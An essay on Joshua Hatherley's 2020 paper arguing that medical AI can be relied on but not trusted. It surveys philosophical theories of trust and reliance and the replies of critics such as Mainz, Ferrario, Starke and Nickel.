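# Joshua Hatherley's "Limits of trust in medical AI": the argument and its critics

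## The paper and the difference between trust and reliance

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), a short paper in medical ethics, Joshua Hatherley argues that doctors and patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it, however accurate it becomes, because only beings with agency can be objects of trust. Medical AI here means software, usually built with machine learning, that performs or helps with diagnosis, prognosis or the choice of treatment. Hatherley also warns that patients who come to depend on it for important decisions may lose some of the trust that now exists between them and their doctors.

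Hatherley was a doctoral student in philosophy at Monash University in Australia when he wrote the four-page paper, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* put online on 27 March 2020. He reprinted it in his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley 2023), and answered the critics who had responded by then. The thesis opposes the physician Eric Topol's 2019 prediction that AI's greatest opportunity in medicine was to restore the old connection and trust between patients and doctors. A preprint of the paper appeared on arXiv in 2025 under a Copenhagen affiliation, which can make the argument look five years newer than it is.

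Policymakers and companies were very interested in trust in AI when Hatherley was writing. IBM published principles for trust and transparency in 2018, and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Much of this interest came from two worries about machine learning. Many systems are opaque, so even specialists struggle to explain a particular output, and some systems are biased against particular groups.

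One response was that accuracy mattered most. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that anyone who wants to secure stakeholders' trust must make a system's accuracy, compared with the available alternatives, a central concern. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had observed that if trusting a model means only being confident in its performance, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy. On that definition, we could judge how much trust medical software deserves by comparing its error rate with that of the doctors it would assist. But Lipton's remark is conditional, so a reader can accept it and still deny, as Hatherley does, that trust is only confidence in performance. Hatherley's objection to the label "trustworthy AI" follows from this denial.

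### Stan and Brendan

Hatherley introduces the distinction with two cases. Stan is a thief. For a month he has watched Jane, a wealthy homeowner, leave her house at nine every Monday morning and return at seven in the evening, and he has planned next Monday's burglary around her absence. In the second case, Brendan has a very painful chronic illness, and his general practitioner, Dr Smith, has supported him through it for 15 years. Lately the pain has been much worse than usual, so he makes an appointment, confident that she can relieve it in some way.

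Stan and Brendan both rely on someone, in that they act on an expectation about how that person will behave. Yet it sounds wrong to say that Stan trusts Jane to leave the house in the way that Brendan trusts Dr Smith to treat him. Hatherley starts from this intuition and asks what explains it.

The two cases differ in several ways, so the intuition alone does not show which difference matters. Stan means Jane harm, and she does not know he exists, while Dr Smith has known Brendan for years and has agreed to look after him. An older, more innocent example removes the suspicion that "trust" sounds wrong for Stan only because he is a criminal. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 essay from which much of the philosophical discussion descends, Annette Baier describes Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant slept in one day, the neighbours might be disappointed,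 but he would not have let them down. They only relied on him, even though they wished him no harm and predicted his habits very well.

A well-founded expectation about how a person will act is not enough for trust, even when the purpose is harmless. Philosophers broadly agree on this but disagree about what else trust requires.

### What turns reliance into trust

For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. She imagines a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, but none of this is trust. They trust the shopkeeper only so far as they count on him to want his customers unharmed. Trust and reliance are often mixed in a single transaction, and reliance can continue after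 trust has gone.

Anyone who depends on another person's goodwill is vulnerable to the limits of that goodwill. Baier therefore first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but not expected ill will, or lack of goodwill. This explains why a person who trusted can feel betrayed, or at least let down, while a person who merely relied can only be disappointed. Baier also thinks of trusting as a kind of entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care and gives the other some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has exceeded that discretion and acted in an untrustworthy way, however good the intention.

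Karen Jones (1996) kept the goodwill requirement and said more about the attitude of the person who trusts. In the definition Hatherley quotes, to trust someone is to be optimistic about her goodwill and to expect confidently that she will be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". Expecting her to be kind in general is therefore not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones also holds that this optimism restricts the inferences one will make about what the other person is likely to do. For example, a trusting patient whose doctor fails to ring back will suppose that the clinic is busy before she supposes that the doctor is indifferent.

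Russell Hardin's account of trust relies less on emotion. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) describes two people in an ongoing relationship who do things for each other. If one is quite sure that the other values the relationship enough to want it to continue, she can trust him, because he has a reason of his own to look after her interests. Hardin calls this trust as encapsulated interest, because her interests have become part of his. He may still let her down, but he has a strong interest in not doing so.

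Hatherley quotes Hardin's requirement, from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, that the trusted person take my interests into account "because they are mine". The definition on the book's first page, which the research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, bases this concern on the trusted person's wish to keep the relationship going. Hardin's trusted person may therefore be quite self-interested, although the quoted line alone sounds close to Baier's goodwill. But Hardin apparently rules out trusting a machine. In another remark that Hatherley quotes, he writes, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". He adds that this would hold even if its makers had programmed it to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. This fits his theory, because such an automaton would have no interests of its own that could come to include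 his.

Baier, Jones and Hardin all focus on the motives of the person being trusted, while the last account in Hatherley's paper focuses on obligation. He takes it from a handbook survey of the field, Nickel and Vaesen's *Risk and Trust* (2012), which distinguishes two meanings of "I expect you to do it". A predictive expectation is a belief that something will happen, and the believer is at most disappointed if it doesn't. A normative expectation is a judgement that it ought to happen, and blame or some other moral criticism is appropriate if it doesn't. Stan expects Jane to go out on Monday only in the predictive sense, whereas Brendan thinks both that Dr Smith will try to help him and that she ought to. On this view, someone who relies on another person, but would not be disposed to blame that person or feel betrayed after a failure, is not a central case of a person who trusts.

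Richard Holton had made a similar point in 1994, and Nickel and Vaesen cite him for the distinction. Hatherley does not mention Holton in his 2020 paper but draws on him in the thesis, together with Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment, when he needs a sharper test to use against his critics. For Holton, to trust someone to do something is to rely on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they succeed. This readiness is part of what he calls the participant stance, the attitude people take towards those they hold responsible. In Holton's example, a car's owner may be angry when it breaks down, but she feels betrayed when a friend lets her down.

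### Where the theories disagree

These accounts all distinguish Stan's case from Brendan's, but they differ over Brendan's when Dr Smith's motives change. Suppose she finds Brendan tiresome and treats him conscientiously only because her profession requires it. On the normative view, Brendan can trust her without making a mistake, because he thinks she ought to treat him well and she accepts that she ought to. For Baier and Jones, he has misjudged her unless she has at least some minimal goodwill towards him. Now suppose instead that she takes trouble over Brendan because he is a loyal patient whose fees she would miss. Hardin can call Brendan's confidence trust, while Baier would class it with reliance on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. Holton's test doesn't directly settle either case, because it concerns Brendan's readiness to feel betrayed and not Dr Smith's motives.

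They also differ over whether checking on someone is compatible with trusting them. Nickel and Vaesen sort theories of trust into families according to whether they treat it as a calculated bet on someone's conduct, a willingness to rely that goes beyond calculation, or a moral attitude. Hardin's theory belongs to the first family. He holds that having more information about the other person and more control over them gives better grounds for trust. Nickel and Vaesen think this runs against a common intuition, which they illustrate with a client who hires a dredging company. If the client investigates the company's whole history, insures against its mistakes and plans to monitor every stage of the work, most people would say that she does not fully trust it, or at least that she no longer needs to. Jones's account of trust as optimism fits this intuition better, as does Baier's view that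 continued surveillance is a sign that trust has failed or has not yet formed.

Some philosophers doubt that Hardin is describing trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, reports Lawrence Becker's objection that this "cognitive" sort of trust is in the end indistinguishable from knowledge and power, and replies that Becker oversimplifies. The goodwill condition is also open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether trust requires optimism about the other person's motives, or only optimism that they will take care of things as entrusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust, but it reports at least one dissenter on the link between trust and betrayal.

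Hatherley claims that medical AI fails the conditions of every familiar theory of trust. He does not choose between the theories, and he may not have to for this argument. But the argument depends on the list of theories being complete, so a defensible theory with weaker conditions would be a problem for him.

### Why trust matters in medicine

Hatherley holds that the difference between trust and reliance matters because trust has two kinds of value in medicine. It has intrinsic value because it gives the relationship between doctor and patient its special character. A patient is sick and vulnerable, and has to put herself in the care of someone with far more knowledge and power. That imbalance places the doctor under a fiduciary obligation, which is a duty to use her authority only for the patient's benefit.

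The instrumental value of trust lies in its effects. Hatherley cites a 2001 article by Mark Hall and colleagues, who found that patients who trust their physicians are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information, submit to treatment and keep to it, take part in research, stay with the same physician and recommend that physician to others. Hatherley adds that patients are more likely to feel cared for by a doctor they trust. Trust may also improve their health directly, for instance through placebo effects, though he describes this as speculation.

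Some of these benefits might follow from reliance alone. A patient who thinks her doctor is competent has a reason to take the tablets, whatever she believes about the doctor's motives. Disclosure is a better example of a benefit that depends on trust. Someone who tells a doctor about an addiction is counting on discretion and decent treatment as well as skill, and could reasonably feel betrayed if the doctor treated her with contempt.

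The intrinsic argument also has a gap. Hatherley writes that illness *forces* patients to place their trust in a doctor. But Nickel and Vaesen say that a person who relies on another only because of coercion or a lack of alternatives does not have a trusting disposition, and Baier's customers at the poisoned shop are in much the same position. A patient with one hospital within reach may rely on its doctors without trusting any of them. Vulnerability makes trust valuable but does not guarantee it, so some of the relationships that Hatherley wants to protect from medical AI may already contain less trust than he supposes.

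All of this concerns interpersonal trust, or trust between individuals. In a footnote, Hatherley distinguishes it from social trust, which people place in groups and institutions such as a particular hospital or the medical profession, and sets social trust aside. The restriction is reasonable in a four-page paper, but it narrows the result. Nickel and Vaesen open their survey chapter with a working definition of trust as willing reliance on a "person or entity". This definition has no moral element and applies readily to the dredging company. Hatherley uses the more demanding, moral conception from the same chapter.

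It is also hard to explain trust in doctors without referring to institutions. Hardin points out that most people cannot fully judge their doctors' competence, and that people can have the ongoing relationships his theory requires with only a limited number of others. Where such a relationship is missing, people turn to substitutes such as certification by a professional body. A theory of interpersonal trust fits Brendan, who has been in Dr Smith's care for 15 years, better than it fits a patient who meets her anaesthetist ten minutes before an operation. Her confidence probably rests on the hospital and the profession at least as much as on the anaesthetist.

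## The argument that medical AI can be relied on but not trusted

Hatherley's 2020 paper combines an argument about what trust is with a forecast about what will happen to patients' trust once software diagnoses better than doctors do. He sets out neither as a list of premises, but the conceptual argument comes to this:

1. Trusting someone to do something takes more than relying on them to do it.
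2. The extra element is either a belief that the trusted party has the right motives, or a judgement that the trusted party ought to do the thing and would deserve blame for failing.
3. Medical AI has no motives.
4. Medical AI cannot bear obligations or deserve blame.
5. So doctors and patients can rely on medical AI, but they cannot trust it.

Hatherley concludes that trust in AI doesn't make sense, even if people feel it. A patient may well feel betrayed by a symptom-checking app, but in Hatherley's view she has misunderstood what kind of thing the app is.

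The second premise draws on both the theories of motive and the theory of obligation, but Hatherley is inconsistent about how the two conditions combine. In one passage of the thesis, he lists concern for another's wellbeing *and* the ability to have obligations as features of trust between people. In another, he writes that trust requires the capacity for motives *or* obligations. The difference doesn't affect the argument if AI has neither capacity. It would matter to a critic who thought that AI could meet one condition, because meeting one would satisfy the "or" version.

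Hatherley offers little argument for his premise that AI has no motives. The premise was hardly controversial for the image-reading systems of 2020, and even his critic Jakob Mainz describes such a system as just an advanced statistical model. Mainz adds that it would probably be reasonable to ask whether we can trust a highly developed conscious AI. The premise therefore holds for a certain kind of software, and greater accuracy alone would not make it false.

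Hatherley supports the premise about obligation with an example in which an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, who then dies an avoidable death. It would seem misguided to blame the system, and people would look instead to its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. His general principle, that a morally responsible agent must be blameworthy when she fails, is slightly too strong. A surgeon whose patient dies through sheer bad luck deserves no blame, and the patient was not wrong to trust her. The argument only requires that the surgeon would have deserved blame had she been careless, and that software cannot deserve blame at all.

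Hatherley then compares trusting an AI to trusting a natural phenomenon. He is completely confident that the sun will rise in the east and set in the west, but he does not trust it to do so in any familiar sense. The example shows clearly that more certainty would not turn reliance into trust. It fits software less well, because nobody made the sun for a purpose, whereas a hospital buys a diagnostic system to do a job and can complain that it ought to work. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) builds a rival account of trust on expectations of this sort.

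### Does AI fail every familiar account?

Hatherley's conclusion goes further than his survey. He writes in one place that *many* accounts of interpersonal trust make it more than reliance, and in another that AI is not an appropriate object of trust under *any* familiar account, but he discusses only four. Of these, only Hardin's treats trust as a calculated bet, an approach Nickel and Vaesen trace back to Thomas Hobbes, and Hardin adds a condition about motives. Nickel and Vaesen also quote a simpler version from Sztompka, who in 1999 called trust "a bet about the future contingent actions of others". Placing a bet requires no view about anyone's goodwill, so if a doctor trusts whatever she is prepared to bet on, she can trust a system that reads scans.

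Hatherley could reply that Sztompka's bet is on the actions of *others*, which presumably means people, so a forecast about software may not qualify. He could add that some psychologists use a separate word for such forecasts. In a 2007 survey that Nickel and Vaesen cite, Earle and colleagues reserve "trust" for cases in which people make themselves vulnerable to someone because they judge that person's intentions or values to be similar to their own. They use "confidence" for the belief, based on experience or evidence, that certain events will occur as expected. In these terms, patients have confidence in accurate software.

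These replies give Hatherley reasons to reject the view of trust as a bet, but it remains a familiar one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes substantial disagreement over how trust relates to reliance, belief, obligation and monitoring, among other things, and the four theories Hatherley surveys are a small sample of the positions people hold. His survey supports the more modest conclusion that AI can't be trusted in any sense that involves motives or obligations.

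### Does trust create obligations?

Hatherley also makes the bolder claim that trust *generates* obligations. If a patient trusts a clinician to do something, and the clinician knows this, the clinician ought to do it or at least genuinely try. He allows exceptions where the trust is misguided or unwelcome. For example, someone might trust a dermatologist friend to take out her wisdom teeth, but the friend acquires no duty to do it because she lacks the skill and presumably does not want the job.

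*Medical AI* (Mainz 2023), a short reply in the same journal, denies that trust creates any obligation by itself, even with these exceptions. In Mainz's counterexample, a clinician, Jones, and his patient, Smith, are both Jehovah's Witnesses, while Smith's wife, Clara, is an atheist. Jones tells Smith that he will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Smith refuses, and says he trusts Jones not to tell Clara about the option. Jones welcomes this trust and stays silent, and Smith dies. On Hatherley's account, Jones had an obligation not to tell Clara. Mainz accepts that confidentiality law may have required Jones to stay silent, but finds it implausible that he was morally obliged to.

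Hatherley's stated exceptions do not cover this case, because Jones knows that Smith trusts him, welcomes that trust, and is able to keep quiet. Hatherley could extend "misguided" to cover trust that someone will do something wrong, since he offers the dermatologist only as an example. But he would then need a criterion for which trust is misguided. Without one, his rule would not specify when trust creates obligations.

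Jones may well have a moral duty of silence, too. Many people think doctors owe patients confidentiality whatever the law requires, and would expect it to cover a refusal of treatment on religious grounds. But if Jones has this duty, it probably comes from his role as a doctor, because he would owe the same silence to a patient who distrusted him. So the case doesn't settle whether trust ever adds an obligation of its own. A single counterexample couldn't show that it never does, just as the fact that a promise to commit a burglary isn't binding doesn't show that promises never create obligations.

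Mainz supports his objection with Paul Faulkner's claim, in *The moral obligations of trust* (2014), that what the trusted person should do depends on how things are in the world, not on the truster's attitudes. Faulkner's own position is more favourable to Hatherley than this claim suggests. He imagines a thirsty traveller who asks for water from the well in front of a homestead. The owner says he can't have it, goes inside and shuts the door. The traveller resents this, not knowing that dead livestock have poisoned the well and that the owner has gone to fetch clean water from a tank. The owner ought to respond to the traveller's need, but the traveller's trusting expectation is a poor guide to what that requires. Faulkner accepts that there is a demand to be trustworthy, but he thinks it comes from one person's dependence on another, which trust only makes more obvious.

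This seems right about medicine. Dr Smith ought to treat Brendan's pain because he is ill and she is his doctor, and she would owe him the same care if he distrusted her. So Mainz is probably right to reject Hatherley's claim that trust generates the obligation, at least as a general rule.

But the argument doesn't need that claim. Brendan can be right that Dr Smith ought to help him only if she can have obligations, whatever their source. Software can't have obligations, so it makes no difference whether they come from trust, dependence or a professional role. Hatherley does not answer Mainz in the thesis, but he sometimes words the condition in this weaker way, as being able to have obligations towards another. The philosophical paper *Betraying Trust* offers some support for that version. It distinguishes being ready to *feel* betrayed, which is a fact about someone's psychology, from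 *being* betrayed, which requires somebody to have violated an obligation. On this distinction, a diagnostic system without obligations could not betray a patient, even if she felt betrayed by it.

### From accuracy to authority

Hatherley's forecast needs further premises, and it takes over the conclusion of the conceptual argument:

6. If medical AI comes to outperform clinicians at diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment, clinicians ought to defer to it.
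7. Epistemic authority, which is the standing of a source whose judgement others have reason to defer to, then passes from the clinician to the machine.
8. Patients who trusted the clinician's judgement now depend on the machine's.
9. They cannot trust the machine (from 5).
10. So relationships in the clinic become shallower, with reliance where there used to be trust.

Hatherley uses the physician Eric Cassell's list of a clinician's four fundamental tasks: diagnosis, prognosis, choosing treatment and identifying the causes of illness. He expects neural networks to be limited at the last of these because they learn from correlations.

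Hatherley does not think that all technology threatens trust. If doctors used AI as they use a stethoscope, a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, the effect on trust would probably be minimal. Patients rely on those instruments to be accurate, but they trust the physician who interprets the readings. A doctor who hears a murmur through a stethoscope still has to decide what it means, whereas a diagnostic system may name the disease for her. The distinction is not sharp, since doctors already accept laboratory results that they could not produce or check themselves. Hatherley's argument depends on how much of the doctor's question the output answers.

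Hatherley describes the new situation with a phrase from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2009 about computer simulation in science. Humphreys thought there were now "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", which left people with an "anthropocentric predicament" about how to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. In medicine, a doctor may have to decide whether to accept a verdict that she could not have reached and cannot independently check.

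Hatherley divides responses to AI within medicine into two camps. Substitutionists expect AI to eventually make doctors obsolete by outperforming them at their main tasks. Extensionists expect it to add to doctors' abilities without replacing them, mainly because AI lacks the emotional intelligence and empathy that healthcare needs. Hatherley points out that extensionists often accept displacement too. He quotes Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol, who wrote in 2016 that doctors would keep their jobs while being "displaced to tasks needing a human element". Doctors displaced in this way could lose the final say on diagnoses.

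Hatherley's main evidence on how AI compared with clinicians in 2020 was a systematic review by Liu, Faes, Kale and colleagues (2019), *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*. They looked for studies that compared deep learning with health professionals at classifying disease from medical images. In the 14 studies that tested both on the same sample, drawn from outside the data used to develop the model, the results were nearly equal. The models detected 87.0% of disease cases and correctly cleared 92.5% of people without the disease, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals. The margins of error overlapped widely, and the comparison used only the most accurate result from each study.

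Hatherley tells readers to treat the finding cautiously, because only 14 of 31,587 articles compared the two groups on the same test data. That makes the research look even scarcer than it was, since 31,587 was the number of results from the initial search. Liu and colleagues judged 82 studies eligible, of which 25 had used outside data, and the 14 came from those 25. But Hatherley was right to be cautious, because the review supported rough equality at reading images, whereas his argument supposes that AI will be better, and at prognosis and treatment as well. He accordingly introduces this supposition with an "if". It is less remote than it was, because Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, mention a skin cancer detection system, recently approved in the UK, that can operate autonomously.

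The premise about deference comes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. They hold that a practitioner who knows of a source more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it. Mainz accepts this too. Hatherley adds that deference serves one of the main purposes of developing medical AI, which is to reduce human error. A doctor who overrules a very reliable system whenever her intuition disagrees will reintroduce many of those errors.

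Kerasidou and Kerasidou reject the premise. They draw on Dylan Popowicz, who argues that doctors have authority because they have mastered a good method of inquiry, not because they hold more true beliefs than other people. A doctor can tell a patient what counts as a good reason for believing something, and can help her work out which treatment suits her situation and values. Kerasidou and Kerasidou add that the aim of medicine is to find out why things happen, while machine learning finds correlations. They conclude that AI should remain one of medicine's tools as long as that is the aim.

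They consider an objection from Alex John London, who notes that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works. They reply that medicine keeps trying to close such gaps, for example through randomised trials. This is true, but it doesn't help much with an individual decision. A patient with a suspicious mole wants to know whether it is cancer. If a system is right more often than her dermatologist, its lack of a causal theory is a weak reason to prefer the dermatologist's answer. Popowicz's point about values is stronger. Whether an elderly patient should have surgery for a slow-growing tumour depends partly on what she is willing to go through, and greater accuracy doesn't settle that. Doctors may therefore have to defer to AI on particular questions without giving up their authority over the whole consultation.

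### Trusting a doctor who defers

Even if doctors do defer, it doesn't follow that patients stop trusting them. According to Angeliki Kerasidou's *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust* (2020), patients' trust rests on believing that clinicians have the right skills and the right motivation. Deference affects only the skills, and knowing when to accept a better instrument's answer is part of being competent. Suppose Dr Smith follows a system's advice about Brendan's pain because it makes fewer mistakes than she does and she wants him to get better. She is acting out of goodwill and doing what she ought to do, so Brendan can still trust her according to every theory of trust that Hatherley surveys.

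Brendan still trusts Dr Smith, but he trusts her with less. For Baier, trusting someone includes giving them some discretion. If Dr Smith must accept the system's answer on diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, she has little discretion over any of them, and Brendan is trusting her mostly to pass on the results kindly. This seems to be the best way to defend the claim that the relationship becomes shallower. How much is lost then depends on how many questions the software takes over and what doctors do with the rest of their time. Nickel expects the takeover to happen task by task, and suggests that clinicians will take on new roles as researchers and managers of care, in which patients will still need to trust them.

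Doctors may also mediate between patients and AI. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes layers of trust, in which patients trust physicians to interpret AI outputs responsibly. In *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about software for diagnosing rare diseases, interviewees suggested that clinicians and patients might find a tool more trustworthy if its user could vouch for it. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed obstetricians and midwives about AI for monitoring babies' heart rates, and found that they wanted it to be reliable but intended to make the decisions themselves. However, these interviews show what clinicians intend, while Hatherley's premise is about what they *ought* to do if the system is better than they are.

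The 2020 paper warns that patients may sacrifice opportunities for trust insofar as they rely on AI *as opposed to* human clinicians. The thesis makes the stronger claim that the more *clinicians* rely on AI, the more their relations with patients will be mere reliance. That doesn't follow, because a patient can continue to trust her doctor even as the doctor relies more on AI.

### Does the forecast need the conceptual claim?

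Nickel thinks it hardly matters to Hatherley's overall argument whether anyone can genuinely trust AI, because if AI becomes more reliable than doctors at their key tasks, it threatens to supplant patients' trust in doctors either way.

If the conceptual argument fails and patients can trust AI in the full sense, a patient who stops trusting her doctor's diagnosis and starts trusting the software's has moved her trust without losing it. To conclude that she is left with something shallower, Hatherley needs a reason why trust in a machine is worse than trust in a doctor, and the conceptual argument is the reason he gives. His wording slightly obscures this, because he writes of patients' trust being displaced from clinicians to AI systems. If he is right about AI, that cannot literally happen, and the patient ends up relying on the machine rather than trusting it.

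Nickel is right about a narrower conclusion. Hatherley values trust partly for what it adds to the relationship between a vulnerable patient and the person looking after her. If she places her trust elsewhere, that relationship has less of it, even if the trust is deserved. When a patient transfers her trust from one doctor to another, the first relationship is weakened in the same way, though she may be no worse off. So someone who thinks AI can be trusted could still share Hatherley's worry about trust in doctors, but would need to explain why the shift is bad for patients.

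In the thesis, Hatherley also uses the conceptual claim in a second practical argument. He argues that talk of trusting AI makes it easier for doctors, hospitals and companies to distance themselves from harm caused by its use, and that patients will be reluctant to trust clinicians who seem unaccountable. This argument depends on the claim that AI cannot bear responsibility, but it would apply even if AI never outperformed any doctor.

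## Arguments that medical AI can be trusted, and Hatherley's replies

Hatherley's critics mostly accept that a diagnostic system doesn't care about patients or deserve blame for its mistakes, but they deny that trust always requires these things. In his thesis, Hatherley answers three sets of critics, arguing throughout that their accounts either fail to separate trust from mere reliance or describe trust in the people who built the software.

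### Relying without checking

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had already proposed a model of trust meant to cover both people and machines in *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019). They call its basic form simple trust. A doctor simply trusts a system when she is willing to rely on it for some purpose and plans to do so without seeking further information about whether it can do the task. She may have tested it thoroughly in the past, as long as she has now stopped.

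Simple trust requires no opinion about the thing trusted. Ferrario and colleagues give the examples of a small child who instinctively trusts his mother, and a tourist who shares no language with a stranger and follows the stranger's hand gestures to his hotel. They call something trustworthy if it has properties that are good reasons to rely on it unchecked. They call it paradigmatic trust when someone believes a system is trustworthy and also stops checking it. They leave duties out of their definitions because they think current AI cannot have moral obligations, so a definition based on moral expectations would exclude it.

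In 2021 they replied to Hatherley, accusing him of begging the question in just this way. They argued that he had taken trust between people as his standard, which only a person could meet.

Hatherley defends his starting point with prototype theory, which holds that people decide whether something belongs to a category by comparing it with the best examples. He cites a 1981 study of lying by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. Deceiving a spouse to hide an affair is a typical lie, while deceiving them to organise their surprise party is a much less typical one. Hatherley argues that trust has the same structure. Trust between friends, partners and colleagues is typical, and trust in animals, institutions or objects is less so. On this view, we find out whether trust in AI belongs in the category by comparing it with the typical cases.

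This is a fair answer to the charge of begging the question, but it fits badly with his conclusion. If trust is a matter of degree, trust in AI would more naturally count as a poor example of trust. Hatherley instead says that AI overlaps so little with the central cases that it falls outside the concept. That is possible, just as a rug isn't a chair even though people sit on it. But he needs some way to measure the overlap. A patient who relies on diagnostic software, like one who relies on a doctor, is vulnerable, cannot check the answer herself, and may stake her life on it. The two sides disagree about whether the software's lack of motives and duties outweighs these similarities, and prototype theory doesn't settle that.

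The theory also conflicts with the form of his 2020 argument, which treats motives or obligations as conditions that anything must meet to be an object of trust. But the research on lying was meant to show that such concepts have no fixed set of essential features.

Hatherley does better when he returns to Stan, the burglar who plans to rob Jane. Suppose that after watching her house for a month, Stan is satisfied that she will be out on Monday and stops watching. By Ferrario and colleagues' definition, he now simply trusts Jane to be out, which seems false. Their fuller notion, paradigmatic trust, doesn't help. Stan would have that too, because he has seen Jane leave on time for a month and knows that this gives him a good reason to rely on her without checking.

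Hatherley also complains, less convincingly, that his critics give no independent reason to define trust by the absence of checking. *Caveat usor* (2023), a paper on trust and vigilance towards AI, likens the critics' approach to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. Even Baier, one of Hatherley's main authorities, later wrote that trust "itself involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits" (quoted in Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But her remark makes reduced checking only part of trust, and Stan's case also suggests that trust involves more.

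Ferrario has since adopted a view for which Stan is not a problem. On this view, trust measures how efficiently someone relies on something, so all reliance involves some trust. The less effort a person spends on monitoring, and the more confident she is of a good result, the more she trusts. Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he also studies the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and gets an engineer to build him a special interface. Bob relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but he trusts it less because he spends more effort doing so.

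By this measure, Stan trusted Jane a little while he was watching her and trusts her more now. This is consistent with Ferrario's account, but it no longer describes the attitude Hatherley had in mind. Ferrario expects some philosophers will always prefer an account modelled on trust between people.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, accept the definition but conclude that doctors should avoid simple trust. They argue that neither regulatory clearance nor good published results entitle a doctor to rely on a system's verdict about a particular patient. Those results describe a population, and a system's errors can repeatedly affect the same kind of patient. They cite a sepsis-warning model used in hundreds of American hospitals, which missed 67% of septic patients in an external test. In their usage, medical AI can be trusted, but a doctor who trusts it has stopped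 doing the checking that her patient needs.

### Ordinary usage and the Berlin key

Georg Starke and colleagues (2021), in *Intentional machines*, note that people speak of trusting local governments, healthcare systems, bridges and cars. If the meaning of a word is usually its use, as Ludwig Wittgenstein held, then trust already extends well beyond persons.

Hatherley replies that a common usage can still be a mistake. He says that envy and jealousy remain distinct, however often people confuse them. Envy is wanting what someone else has, while jealousy is the fear that someone will take what one has. Many people say they are jealous of a friend's new car when they mean that they are envious.

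Envy and jealousy do remain distinct emotions, but that doesn't settle what the words mean. If most speakers call envy of a car "jealousy", the word has arguably acquired a second meaning. Hatherley also can't easily dismiss usage, because his own argument starts from the observation that it sounds wrong to say Stan trusts Jane. He would do better to say that "trust" has a strict sense and a loose sense, in which people trust bridges, and that talk about bridges is no evidence about the strict one. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* comes close to this. It raises the same worry that calling technology trustworthy is a category mistake, but it also takes up Starke and colleagues' point about ordinary language.

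Starke and colleagues also argue that medical AI has intentions of a kind. They borrow an example from Bruno Latour, a theorist of how people and objects act together. Some Berlin apartment houses once had a key that tenants couldn't pull out of the lock after opening the door. To get it back, they had to push it through the keyhole, go in, and lock the door behind them. For Latour, an object that steers people towards some end in this way is an agent within a larger system of people and things. Starke and colleagues think the same is true of medical AI, which puts its developers' intentions into effect in the clinic. In a weaker version of the argument, a doctor may trust a system because she trusts the people who develop and regulate it.

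Hatherley answers that he excluded AI because it lacks motives and obligations, not merely because it is non-human, and that steering people's behaviour doesn't give it either. If a carpenter builds a dining table to impress his family, the motive is the carpenter's, not the table's. Likewise, developers may want to make patients healthier, but their software has no motives.

The table is a slightly unfair comparison, since it carries out the carpenter's plan only by standing there, while the key enforces the landlord's rule every night. But using the key instead wouldn't change the result, because a tenant who resents having to lock the door resents the landlord, not the key.

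Starke and colleagues are more convincing when they treat intentions as a separate aspect of trust, alongside reliability and competence. Suppose a prescribing system always recommends its maker's own drug when two drugs are equally good. It would never give a medically worse answer, so its accuracy would look excellent. A doctor who found out could still reasonably feel betrayed by the company, though not by the software.

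### Giving software discretion

Nickel gives the strongest of the rival accounts. In his view, a doctor trusts a system when she is disposed to give it discretion over something that matters, because she expects it to do the job well and thinks it ought to. He takes the idea of discretion from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Someone has discretion over a question when they have the authority to settle it and no principle formulated beforehand determines the answer, even if the factors to be weighed are known.

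In Nickel's example, a doctor used to decide whether a fragile patient should receive some treatment by using a few readily available data and her own observations. Her hospital then adopts a system that gives each patient a colour-coded risk score, and she now decides largely by the score. She thinks the system ought to get this right because that is what it is for. Nickel calls the system "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". The obligation belongs to the developers, who invited her to hand over part of her professional judgement and so must make sure that the system deserves it. Nickel counts this as an advantage over simple trust, under which a doctor who stops checking too soon is the only one to blame.

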